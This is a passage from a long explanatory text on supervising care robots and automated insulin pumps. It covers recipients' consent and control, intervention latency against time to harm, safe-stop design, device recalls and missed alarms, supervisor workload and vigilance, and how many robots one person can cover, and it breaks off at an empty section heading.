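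Lazar and colleagues doubt that showing the operators' faces would have been better, since the cartoon may have made it easier to talk to strangers. The women's complaints do support telling recipients that a person is there and letting the operator be known by a name. The evidence comes from interviews with ten women who mostly managed well without the device, and lonelier or frailer people might feel differently. A robot that can also enter the bedroom would probably feel more intrusive than a tablet.

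### Refusing a connection

In PetTalk, the pet's eyes were open during a conversation and closed the rest of the time, to show when operators could see. The women could also put tape over the camera, though operators could still hear them. Lazar and colleagues recommend a "do not disturb" setting that people can leave on indefinitely. A care robot needs the same setting, with a physical camera cover and a microphone switch, because a recipient can check these for herself.

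These signals help people with dementia less. A cartoon's closed eyes help only people who remember what the signal means, and someone who agreed to an operator one day may not know the next day why the robot has a different voice. Seven of the nine women in the PetTalk study who took a cognitive test scored in a range that can indicate mild impairment. They still understood that people were behind the cartoon, but someone with more advanced dementia might not.

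*The Robot Should Be Programmed for Me* (Conde, Fischedick and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people with dementia felt a sense of presence and connection when relatives or health professionals called through a telepresence robot. An operator who is a stranger and speaks through a humanoid is a harder case, because the recipient may mistake her for the robot or for a daughter. She should give her name and say where she is every time she connects, and again if the recipient seems confused. A small, regular team of operators would make recognition easier.

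A robot could also ask for the recipient's permission before an operator looks through its camera. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that asks Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia in New Hampshire, to answer yes or no before it starts an exercise video. But a recipient may say yes out of habit, so the operator also has to watch for signs of refusal. If the recipient turns away or puts a towel over the camera, the operator should treat that as a no, even if a relative has signed the consent form.

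Emergencies need an exception, because a person who has fallen may be unable to answer. The recipient, or her family if she no longer can, should decide beforehand which alarms allow an operator to connect without an answer and who is told afterwards.

If the recipient cuts the video while the robot is moving, the operator can no longer see where it is going. The robot therefore has to stop its wheels at the same moment and keep holding anything that would hurt someone if it fell.

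### Letting the recipient hold the controls

Remote operators can reduce a care recipient's autonomy even when she agrees to every connection. An operator can usually fetch a cup faster than a woman with a walking frame, but if the operator always fetches it, she walks less and makes fewer small decisions. The operator also works for somebody else. PetTalk's operators kept returning to food and medication because that was their job, whatever the women wanted to talk about. Software may reduce autonomy too, as in Wilson's example of the guide robot that approached blind people unasked.

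The strength of this argument depends on what the recipient could do without the operator. Someone who can't bend down loses nothing when an operator picks up her keys at her request, but she does lose something if the operator decides that her living room needs tidying.

One reply is that recipients can operate the robot themselves. Some disabled people already steer robot arms mounted on their wheelchairs, and Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, cite surveys in which disabled users preferred to share control with the robot over both full automation and doing all the steering. Steering every movement of an arm is tiring, so the software takes over part of it. It combines the two commands like this:

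*a* = *β* × *a*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *β*) × *a*<sub>H</sub>

Here *a*<sub>H</sub> is the movement the human commands with a joystick, *a*<sub>R</sub> is the movement the software proposes, and *a* is what the arm does. The number *β*, between 0 and 1, sets the software's share of control. Suppose the user commands a joint to turn right at 4 degrees per second, while the software proposes turning it left at the same speed. If *β* is 0.75, the joint turns left at 2 degrees per second. When the two speeds are equal, the joint turns in the user's direction only if *β* is below 0.5.

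Older methods give the software a list of tasks, such as reaching for one of two cups. If the user steers the arm towards the fridge, the software treats this as an error and pulls the arm back towards a cup. Jonnavittula and colleagues' software learns from the user. After she has opened the fridge several times, it recognises the start of the movement and raises *β* to help. When a movement is unlike any she has made before, it lowers *β* and gives control back to her. In their tests, it did as well as existing methods on known tasks and better on new ones. However, two of the three user studies involved people without disabilities, and the third was a pilot with one disabled user.

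Older people can learn to operate a robot too. In a laboratory in Germany, Conde and colleagues had 14 older adults drive a telepresence robot, and 12 could imagine using one long term. None had a physical or cognitive impairment, so the result doesn't apply to most care-home residents.

The recipient can keep control of the arm only if she can form a plan and work an input device, such as a joystick or a tube that she sips and puffs on. If she can, a remote operator should be a backup she calls when the arm gets stuck, and she should have a button that sets *β* to zero. Someone with advanced dementia can't control the arm this way, but an operator can still leave her some decisions, for example by holding up two cardigans and waiting until she reaches for one.

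## How fast an intervention must be

A remote operator can help only if her correction takes effect before the recipient gets hurt, and the same goes for any other supervisor. In short:

intervention latency < time to harm

The time a supervisor takes to correct a fault and the time before the fault does harm both vary from one fault to the next, so comparing their averages can mislead. Suppose a supervisor usually corrects a fault in 1.5 seconds but takes six seconds one time in eight because she is looking elsewhere. If the fault does harm after four seconds, she will be too late one time in eight, even though her average is about two seconds.

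### Where the time goes

Suppose a robot is feeding a man in a care home while a supervisor watches on a screen in another building. The man turns his head to cough, and the robot keeps moving the spoon towards him at 0.25 metres per second. The supervisor's latency has seven parts. The times here are invented but plausible.

| Part | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The camera captures the turn of his head | 0.10 |
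| Notification | The picture reaches her screen | 0.15 |
| Attention | She looks at the right part of the picture | 0.30 |
| Understanding | She realises that the robot is not reacting | 0.40 |
| Decision | She decides to stop it and presses the button | 0.25 |
| Transmission | Her command reaches the robot | 0.15 |
| Stopping | The arm brakes | 0.15 |

The total is 1.5 seconds, in which the spoon travels

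0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 metres

or about 38 cm. (The true distance is a centimetre or two shorter, because the arm slows down as it brakes.) If the spoon was 10 cm from the man's face when he turned, it hits him after 0.4 seconds. For the supervisor to stop it within 10 cm, the arm would have to move at less than 7 cm per second.

The supervisor spends almost two thirds of the time noticing, understanding and deciding. People waiting for a light who only have to press a button react in about a quarter of a second, but drivers typically need about 1.5 seconds to brake for something unexpected. The teacher who supervised the school robot in Plymouth took more than 1.5 seconds for four of her eight answers in the published minute, although she knew that suggestions would keep coming.

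Machines account for less of the delay than the operator does. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a distance of 10,000 km adds at least 0.05 seconds in each direction. Video compression and a busy wireless network often add more. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second takes 0.125 seconds to stop if it slows down at 2 metres per second squared. Even with an instant network and perfect brakes, the spoon would travel 26 cm while the operator reacts. A connection can also drop, so a remotely supervised robot needs to enter a safe state by itself when it loses the signal.

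The distance a robot moves before a supervisor stops it is proportional to its speed. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) describes a prototype that lifts a person's whole weight at about 0.03 metres per second. With a latency of 1.5 seconds, it would move less than 5 cm before a supervisor stopped it. In exercise mode, where it carries only part of the person's weight, it can rise at 0.35 metres per second and would move about 53 cm. The same supervisor might therefore be quick enough for the transfer but too slow for the exercise. For safety, the researchers tested the transfer mode with weight plates of up to 96 kg instead of participants.

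### From under a second to several hours

Time to harm differs enormously between the things that can go wrong in care. These are rough figures.

| Event | Time to harm | Who or what could act in time |
|---|---|---|
| A woman slips from a robot's arms, 80 cm above the floor | 0.4 seconds | The robot |
| A man loses his balance while using a robotic walking aid | About a second | The walking aid, or someone already holding him |
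| A man chokes on food from a feeding robot | A few minutes | A trained person nearby |
| A child's blood glucose falls too low at night | Ten minutes to an hour | The insulin pump, then a parent |
| A chatbot makes a lonely man more and more distressed | Minutes to hours | A supervisor reading live, or sometimes one who reads later |

The first figure is the time a free fall of 0.8 m takes, √(2 × 0.8 / 9.81) ≈ 0.4 seconds. No supervisor can see the slip, understand it and press a button in that time.

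Choking that completely blocks the airway can begin to damage the brain after about four minutes. A remote supervisor can notice it in time, but stopping the feeding robot does not clear the resident's airway. She has to call someone who can, and the response time then includes the time that person takes to reach the resident. A care home that uses a feeding robot therefore needs trained staff within a minute or two of the table, even if the robot never makes a mistake.

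Interventions in conversations are the hardest to time because nobody can say exactly when the fault began. One cruel reply may do harm at once, while flattery may take weeks. A doctor who reviews messages within 15 minutes will be in time to prevent harm in some conversations but not in others.

### What the machine has to do by itself

If a fault can hurt someone in under a second, people have to do their part beforehand by limiting how fast and how hard the machine can move. A simple model of a collision shows what these limits achieve. If a moving part with mass *m* and speed *v* hits a body that gives way like a spring with stiffness *k*, the greatest force is

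*F* = *v* × √(*m* × *k*)

If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a soft part of the body at 0.25 metres per second, and that part has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the impact produces a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. Halving the speed halves the force, and so does padding that reduces the contact stiffness to a quarter.

This formula assumes that the motor has stopped pushing. If it keeps pushing, for example when the arm traps a hand against a bed rail, the force keeps rising, so the robot also needs a limit on motor force. The right limit depends on the recipient, since a push that an adult would barely notice can tear a frail person's skin. Certification standards cover these limits in detail.

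Contact sensors let the robot react to a touch without waiting for a human. An arm that moves at 0.25 metres per second and checks for contact 30 times a second travels less than a centimetre between checks. Contact sensing works well for a robot that should not touch anyone, but a robot that lifts people touches them throughout the lift. Its software has to distinguish a secure hold from a slip or a person's trapped arm, which is much harder than detecting contact.

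Designers can also leave the riskiest part of a movement to the recipient. A feeding robot can stop the spoon a few centimetres from the recipient's lips and wait for the person to lean forward. This works only if the person can move their head and neck.

### When stopping causes harm

While a robot is supporting someone or delivering a drug, switching it off can be as dangerous as the fault that prompted it. The safe state has to suit what the machine is doing at that moment.

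| Machine | What a sudden stop can do | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding robot with the spoon in the mouth | Leave a rigid spoon between the man's teeth as he coughs | Let the arm give way, then draw the spoon slowly straight back |
| Walking aid | Tip the user over the frame | Slow down over a step or two, then lock the wheels |
| Lifting robot | Leave the person hanging in the air | Hold her, then lower her onto the nearest surface |
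| Insulin pump | Leave the body short of insulin within hours | Continue with a preset dose and sound an alarm |

Before a lifting robot takes a person's weight, it can let go and back away, but after that it must not let go. A supervisor shouldn't have to remember which stage the robot has reached, so the stop button should trigger the right fallback for that stage. Staff also need a way to lower the person by hand if the power fails.

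A safe state also has its own time to harm. Someone with fragile skin may tolerate being suspended in a robot's arms for a minute but could be injured after an hour. The safe state gives a human more time to arrive, but someone still has to make sure that a human comes.

### A robot that lifts a mannequin into a wheelchair

AIREC is a humanoid care robot on wheels that researchers in Tokyo and Edinburgh are teaching to move people from a bed to a wheelchair. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report that the robot transferred a medical mannequin without human intervention, which to their knowledge no humanoid had done before. Earlier Japanese robots lifted real people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver did part of the work, such as lifting the legs.

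The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, perhaps a third the weight of a slim adult that height. The researchers loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task. AIREC can carry about 35 kg at most. According to Miller and colleagues, holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would require about 375 newton metres of turning force from each shoulder motor, but the present motors are rated at 220.

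AIREC's software learned the task in simulation through reinforcement learning, trying many movements and keeping those that earned a reward. There, it adjusted the robot's movements 30 times a second and coped with bodies weighing 11 to 33 kg. The researchers also imitated spasms by pushing the simulated person's chest at random with a force of 300 to 500 newtons. With this training, the robot learned to put its left hand over the person's shoulder and hold her closer to its body.

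A secure hold protects someone during a spasm that is over before a supervisor can react. But it could hurt a person with brittle ribs, or make it harder for her to show that she wants to be put down. Nobody can test for these risks on a simulated body that has no measure of pain or comfort.

The physical robot did not use these reactions. The researchers slowed movements recorded in simulation to a third of their original rate and replayed them on the robot, which did not adjust them to what was happening to the mannequin. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and Miller and colleagues do not report how often it failed. They say the demonstration shows only that the movement is physically possible. "No human intervention" therefore describes the successful runs and does not mean that the robot could work safely without a supervisor.

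AIREC also has automatic safety stops. One halts the robot if it is about to lose its balance, and others halt it if a joint exceeds its limits for turning force or position error. The joint stops occurred often as the robot lowered the mannequin into the wheelchair, and the researchers could not eliminate them. If the robot were holding a person, such a stop would protect its joints but could leave her hanging just above the seat. A nurse would then have to take her weight, or the robot would need a second way to lower her.

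Remote takeover may not solve this problem. In a separate attempt, an expert tried to lift the mannequin by controlling AIREC through a robotic puppet, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the expert could compensate. This is only weak evidence about supervisors, because the expert had to perform the entire lift and the paper gives no reaction times. Still, someone who takes over after a patient has started to slip has a harder job than someone in control from the start.

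Miller and colleagues want future versions to have touch sensors all over the body and arms that limit their own force. They also point out that there is no guarantee a typical neural network will still act safely after a small change in the situation. Until there is one, limits on speed and force should work independently of the network.

### How an insulin pump doses a child

Low blood glucose develops slowly enough for a parent to help. Automated insulin delivery is also much further developed than robot lifting, and very young children already use it. CamAPS FX is approved from age one and Omnipod 5 from age two, according to *Real-world evaluation of safety and efficacy of AHCL systems in young children*.

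Edris, Mohamad and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, describe how these systems work:

1. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and reports it every one to five minutes.
2. An algorithm on the pump or a phone predicts how the level will change over the next few hours.
3. The pump delivers more insulin if glucose is rising, and less or none if it is falling.

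The Cambridge algorithm recalculated the insulin dose every 8 to 12 minutes in *Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia According to Type of Diabetes*, a study of adults. A parent or another carer enters a toddler's carbohydrates at mealtimes.

Edris and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials with 888 children and adolescents. In the trials that mainly measured time in the target range, automated delivery added roughly two to three hours a day. It did not increase the time children spent with low glucose. The case for automation is therefore strong, and the remaining problem is what happens when part of the system fails.

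A rough calculation shows why parents could not do the controller's job at night. Suppose a sleeping child's glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) a minute towards 54, which doctors consider seriously low. The sensor may need five minutes to report the fall, a parent five minutes to wake up and reach the bed, and sugar about 15 minutes to work. In those 25 minutes the level falls by another 50, so the alarm would have to sound at

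54 + 2 × 25 = 104 mg/dL

The Cambridge algorithm's default glucose target in the adult study was 104 mg/dL. An alarm at that level would keep waking parents when nothing was wrong. The controller instead reduces insulin early, while everyone is asleep.

But the controller can't take back insulin already in the body. The British hospital guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* warns staff not to rely on suspending the pump to treat low blood sugar, because that does not work quickly enough. If the patient can manage the pump, she should have 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate. A child too young to get it for herself still needs a parent, who needs an alarm to know when to give it.

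### When the pump hands control back

If the controller fails but the pump still works, closed-loop systems switch to a preset background dose, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*. This is safe only if the preset dose is right. A controller that adjusts the dose all day can hide that a growing child's preset dose is months out of date. Parents and doctors should review the preset dose regularly, even if the pump hardly ever uses it.

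Omnipod 5 also shows an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert if glucose stays high while the controller is already giving the maximum insulin allowed. The alert tells the user to check the glucose level and respond. According to a US Food and Drug Administration recall record, the alert reacts to high glucose and does not detect a leak directly.

In 2026, some Omnipod 5 pods had a small tear in the internal tubing, so insulin could leak inside the pod and never reach the body, in some cases without an alarm. The manufacturer had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice. We can't calculate the risk per child from that figure without knowing how many faulty pods were in use, but it shows how long a fault can go unnoticed when the pump's own records look normal.

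Interrupted delivery is a familiar problem with insulin pumps. In a trial with children aged two to five, 60 percent of those with automated delivery had an adverse event, compared with 32 percent of those without it. Edris and colleagues attribute most of the difference to high glucose caused by problems with the infusion set, the tube and cannula that carry insulin into the body. In *International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes Clinical Practice Consensus Guidelines 2024*, Biester, Berget and colleagues (2024) stress that families must recognise such failures promptly, because a lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They also mention algorithms that compare glucose readings with the insulin delivered to detect a failed infusion set. Such an algorithm could alert a parent before glucose has been high for hours.

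In 2025 Tandem Diabetes Care, another pump maker, corrected a software defect that made its pumps miscalculate the glucose trend after some gaps in the sensor data. The pumps could then give too little or too much insulin, according to the FDA record of the recall.

Two other Tandem faults show how a badly chosen safe state can hurt people. In certain t:slim X2 pumps, a wiring problem in the alarm speaker could make the pump stop delivering insulin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for this model, which people as young as two use, lists 59 injuries and no deaths. In the Mobi pump, software could wrongly detect a fault in the vibration motor. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the Mobi, Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025.

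Tandem's engineers may have had a good reason to make the pump stop when its speaker fails, since it could no longer sound an alarm about another fault. But stopping the pump cuts off the child's insulin, even though the speaker plays no part in delivering it. If the rest of the pump works, it would probably be safer to continue the preset dose for a few hours and alert the family through a second device. Tandem planned an update for the t:slim X2 that detects speaker faults earlier and adds persistent vibration alerts. Families also need another way to give insulin, such as an injection pen, because no software update can rule out pump failure.

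### When the parent's phone stays silent

A parent often supervises from another room or from work. The glucose sensor sends its readings to the child's phone, which passes them over the internet to an app on the parent's phone. Usually the parent can see the glucose level and receive alarms but can't change the insulin dose. If the child's glucose falls during a lesson, the parent has to call the child or the school.

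Every step in this chain can fail. The FDA (2025) warned in February 2025 that some users of diabetes devices had not received or not heard alerts from their phones. It named several causes:

- The phone is in "do not disturb" or "focus" mode, or the app does not have permission to send notifications.
- The phone has put the app into "deep sleep" because nobody has opened it for a while.
- New earphones or a car's audio system have changed the volume or blocked the alert.
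- The phone has installed an operating system update that the medical app does not support.

The regulator advises users to turn off automatic system updates until they know the app is compatible, and to check their alert settings at least once a month. If a setting changes at a random time between monthly checks, the alarm will be silent for about 15 nights on average. A short weekly test would reduce that to three or four.

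A dedicated receiver avoids the phone's settings but can have its own faults. Dexcom recalled certain glucose receivers because their speakers could fail to sound an alert, and the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* notice lists at least 56 injuries. The company tells users to test the speaker every time they charge the receiver, but warns that a speaker that passes can still fail later. In a separate recall, a design error in Dexcom's apps caused users to miss the "Sensor Failed" alert, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Dexcom issues new recall for CGM apps due to safety risk*. That error had not led to any known injuries.

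These failures are dangerous because a parent hears nothing whether the child is fine or the alarm is broken. The parent's phone should therefore sound an alarm if it has not received a reading for, say, 20 minutes. This would catch a failed sensor, a flat battery in the child's phone and a lost connection. It would not catch a parent's phone being on silent, but a second device in the bedroom would help with that.

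A working alarm also has to wake someone. *CGM alarms*, from the Texas hospital network Children's Health, reassures families that they are not alone if they have discovered in the morning that an alarm had been sounding for a while or that their child had slept through one. Adding more alarms can make this worse. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) describes alarm fatigue as the most common reason people stop using diabetes technology. An alarm for missing data should therefore not sound during the short gaps that occur every night.

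### A hand robot with no therapist in the room

Some robots can work safely without live supervision if they are simple enough and the recipient can take over part of the supervisor's role. At a Swiss rehabilitation clinic, 13 stroke patients aged 49 to 77 gradually learned to train alone with the ReHapticKnob, a tabletop robot with two handles that move the fingers and forearm (Devittori, Dinacci and colleagues, 2024, *Unsupervised robot-assisted rehabilitation after stroke*).

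In the first week, a therapist explained the robot and the exercises during five 45-minute sessions. In the second week, she stayed in the room but intervened only if the patient asked or if necessary, for example for safety. She then used a checklist to decide whether the patient was ready to use the robot without a therapist. Those who passed could do so whenever they liked for the next two weeks.

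Twelve of the 13 patients reached this stage, one of them after an extra week of practice. There were no adverse events. Over two full weeks, patients trained for an average of six hours on top of their usual therapy and worked about as hard and as accurately as they had with a therapist present.

Several things made this possible. The robot moved only the patient's hand and forearm while the patient sat at a table, so a fault could not make anyone fall. If someone pushed too hard, the robot went into a safety mode and blocked the handles. Software also made some of the therapist's routine decisions, adjusting the difficulty and adding harder exercises as the patient improved. Patients logged in with a fingerprint and had only a few buttons to learn.

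The choice of patients also mattered, because the researchers excluded people with moderate to severe cognitive or language problems and people with severe pain in the affected arm. Severe physical disability was less of an obstacle. Four patients needed staff to take them to the robot in a wheelchair, and three of them later trained without a therapist. The fourth had the lowest cognitive score in the group, but one patient is too few to set a threshold.

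None of the 12 patients had an adverse event, which is encouraging but weak evidence from so small a group. By the calculation used for the AMIE chatbot, the true rate could still be as high as 22 percent of patients. The clinic also had staff in the building, which a patient at home would not have.

The two patients who had trouble show what a home version would need. One kept pushing so hard that the robot blocked the handles, and he needed someone's help to continue each time. The other could not at first fasten the Velcro straps that hold the fingers to the robot, because his other arm was weak too. Someone who can't fasten a strap may not be able to undo it either. Before a patient trains alone at home, a therapist should watch him free his hand while the handles are blocked, and the patient should have a call button within reach of his other hand.

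## What supervisors can attend to, and how many systems each can cover

The supervisor who needed 1.5 seconds to stop the feeding robot was already looking at her screen, which showed only that robot. She would take longer if she were also calming an upset resident, answering a call from a second robot or struggling to stay awake. Intervention latency therefore depends on workload, the mental and physical effort that supervision demands, and she can be slowed by too much workload or too little.

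### How to measure workload

The most common measure of workload is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. After a task, the supervisor rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, her effort and frustration, and how poorly she thinks she did. The "raw" score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, she also chooses which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs, and each rating is counted as many times as she chose its scale.

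The questionnaire can detect large differences. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people rated a drilling task, and their average raw score was 61.7 when they steered the robot remotely and 32.9 when it did part of the work itself. But more autonomy does not always lower the score. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021) compared three interfaces that let the robot run by itself for different amounts of time. Workload was highest with the least autonomous interface. The other two did not differ significantly, even though one let the robot run by itself for much longer. Perhaps people kept watching the robot during that time.

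A total workload score can hide which kinds of effort contributed to it. *Intuitive, Efficient and Ergonomic Tele-Nursing Robot Interfaces*, by Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, gives workload figures for the earlier comparison of a gamepad, pen-like devices and body movements. The eight nursing students sorted six items into two baskets while answering arithmetic questions.

| | Gamepad | Pen-like devices | Body movements |
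|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64 | 76 | 36 |
| Physical demand | 18 | 27 | 44 |
| Weighted NASA-TLX total | 46 | 56 | 37 |
| Time per arithmetic question | 16 s | 20 s | 13 s |
| Errors with the robot | 8.6 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Time to finish sorting | 745 s | 1,367 s | 404 s |

Body movements had the lowest total but by far the highest physical demand. Time pressure also had zero weight in the total, which would be a poor choice when assessing someone who supervises a feeding robot. The students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so it can't show whether one of them was overwhelmed for ten seconds during the task.

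The arithmetic questions are a second task, and each answer should take longer the more attention the robot needs. Three registered nurses also tried the controls, and took 18 to 46 seconds per question with the gamepad and 15 to 17 with body movements. A second task measures spare attention more directly than a questionnaire, but it also adds to the workload. This method should be used in rehearsals, because a therapist can't stop to do arithmetic while a child is waiting for her.

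Counting inputs is easier, because the software can do it during a real session. Lin and colleagues counted how often people switched between controlling the robot's arms and its base. The nurses switched 20 to 38 times with the gamepad, 55 to 64 times with the pen-like devices and never with body movements, which have no modes to switch between. Controlling the robot with body movements still took effort, which the count of switches did not capture. Counts can also miss a change in how hard the work feels, as they did with the teacher who trained the SPARC robot.

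Eye trackers record where a supervisor looks and how her pupils change, without interrupting her. But pupils also respond to light, and a supervisor can look straight at a child's face without noticing that the child wants to stop. Evaluators still have to plant faults to find out whether a supervisor would catch them.

### Attention divided between the robot and the people

Kaspar is a child-sized humanoid robot for autistic children, developed at the University of Hertfordshire. Its operator has to watch the child while making the robot respond suitably. Wood, Zaraki and colleagues (2019), in *Developing Kaspar*, call the workload very high and consider the arrangement unsustainable in the long term.

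The researchers had already tried full autonomy in a game that children played with motion controllers strapped to their arms. This freed the adult from operating the robot, but nobody could adjust the game during play, so the researchers could not use it with children who had greater support needs. The newer version instead shows the operator two suggested actions, one based on what the sensors detect and one based on what should come next in the game, and the operator chooses between them.

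Wood and colleagues tested this version at a school with four autistic children in 11 interactions. It worked without noticeable delay, but the lighting sometimes interfered with object recognition and a researcher had to override the robot. They give no workload figures, so we don't know whether the new version gave the operator more time for the child. A wrong suggestion could even leave her less time, by drawing her eyes to the screen just when the child expects an answer.

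In a German care home, a 1.8-metre robot on wheels joined a two-hour group session for six to eight people with dementia. Engineers first controlled it from outside the room. When therapists took over with a tablet, they had to concentrate so hard on the controls that they could not attend enough to the group, according to *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024). A focus group that included therapists, a nurse and a resident with dementia asked for simpler and partly automated controls.

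The same robot also freed the therapists' attention. While it read the news aloud or led karaoke, they could watch the group, rest their voices or help somebody to the toilet. A toilet trip requires a second therapist, because otherwise the robot is left alone with a group of people with dementia.

Wasic and colleagues did not measure workload, and their account rests on written notes from four meetings. Still, their findings agree with the Kaspar team's experience and with a larger laboratory study. In Gutman (2021), *Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care*, 80 students stood in for caregivers and assembled something with a robot arm. Participants who had other tasks at the same time preferred more automation. The students had no patient to look after, so caregivers at a bedside might prefer automation more strongly, or be more cautious about it.

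### Too little to do

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft spent hours watching for faint signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped twice as far. Observers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

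Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined this problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch it for rare faults, which people do badly. The operator also loses practice at running the process by hand, yet has to take over when something unusual happens and the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most investment in training operators.

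People also check a system less when they have come to rely on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it kept changing. In a follow-up where participants only had to watch the engines, they caught nearly all of the missed faults. So a therapist who is busy with a child may be particularly prone to complacency about a robot that usually gets things right.

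People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. As a care robot improves, its errors become rarer, and its supervisor's task becomes more like the second search.

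AI can mislead medical experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 and 46 percent of the time, respectively. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterwards. The drop fits the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, though other changes at the centres could explain part of it.

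A therapy session is usually shorter than Mackworth's clock test, the therapist talks and moves around, and a child holds attention better than a pointer. Many faults are also easier to see than the slightly longer jumps Mackworth's observers had to spot. A night shift in a remote support centre is much closer to the clock test, and harder in one respect, because signals are rarer. Mackworth's observers had one to find every two and a half minutes on average, while the physicians who watched AMIE saw 100 conversations without needing to stop one.

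### How many robots one person can cover

Fan-out is the standard estimate of how many robots one supervisor can handle. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to restore that performance.

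Suppose that each robot can run for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of help. After helping the first robot, the supervisor has 10 minutes before it needs her again, enough to help five others for 2 minutes each. Counting the first one, she can cover six:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 10 / 2 + 1 = 6

This is an upper bound. It leaves her no free time, and it works only if the robots call in turn, like patients with appointments. Real calls come at irregular times. If each robot calls at random, on average after 10 minutes of running, the chance that at least one of the other five calls during a 2-minute intervention is

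1 − e^(−5 × 2 / 10) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 percent

The formula for fan-out says nothing about how long that robot then has to wait, but queueing theory does. For *N* robots, the share of time in which the supervisor has nothing to do is

*P*₀ = 1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *n*)!] × (IT / NT)^*n*, summed from *n* = 0 to *N*

and the average wait before she starts to help is

wait = *N* × IT / (1 − *P*₀) − NT − IT

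The table assumes that interventions vary randomly in length, averaging 2 minutes, and that the supervisor answers calls in the order they arrive.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | none |
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 1 minute 18 seconds |
| 5 | 72% | 60% | 2 minutes |
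| 6 | 81% | 72% | 2 minutes 51 seconds |

With six robots, almost three quarters of calls have to wait, and the average wait is nearly three minutes. That is far too long for feeding robots, because a choking resident may have only about four minutes. Even with three robots, about one call in five waits more than a minute. That may be acceptable for robots that can safely stand still, but a robot holding someone up in its arms should not be in the queue at all.

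Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time (WT) to the formula for drones:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the care example, the waiting time depends on the number of robots. With six robots, the formula gives about three as the number a supervisor can cover, so six is too many. With four, the wait is 1.3 minutes and the formula gives 10 / 3.3 + 1 ≈ 4, which matches. Four robots also keep the supervisor busy for less than 70 percent of the time. Operators perform significantly worse above that level, according to studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

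Even four may be too many, because this calculation assumes the supervisor notices every call immediately. Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising four simulated drones and found that the largest delays arose when operators did not realise a drone needed attention. Including all the delays lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Capacity still fell by 36 percent with highly automated drones that needed people only for exceptions.

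Neglect time is also hard to know in advance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run before they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people left them alone. Users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or gave the robots only short tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. A supervisor who watches a spoon all the way to a man's mouth is attending to the robot even if she never touches the controls, so for that part of the meal neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one.

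In a mixed group, the robot that needs the most frequent attention limits how many robots one supervisor can cover. Crandall and colleagues point out that each robot's neglect time, the time it can be left unattended, has to be long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. If one robot can be left for only a minute, she can't spend 2 minutes helping another, even if the rest can be left for much longer.

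### Experiments with one operator and several robots

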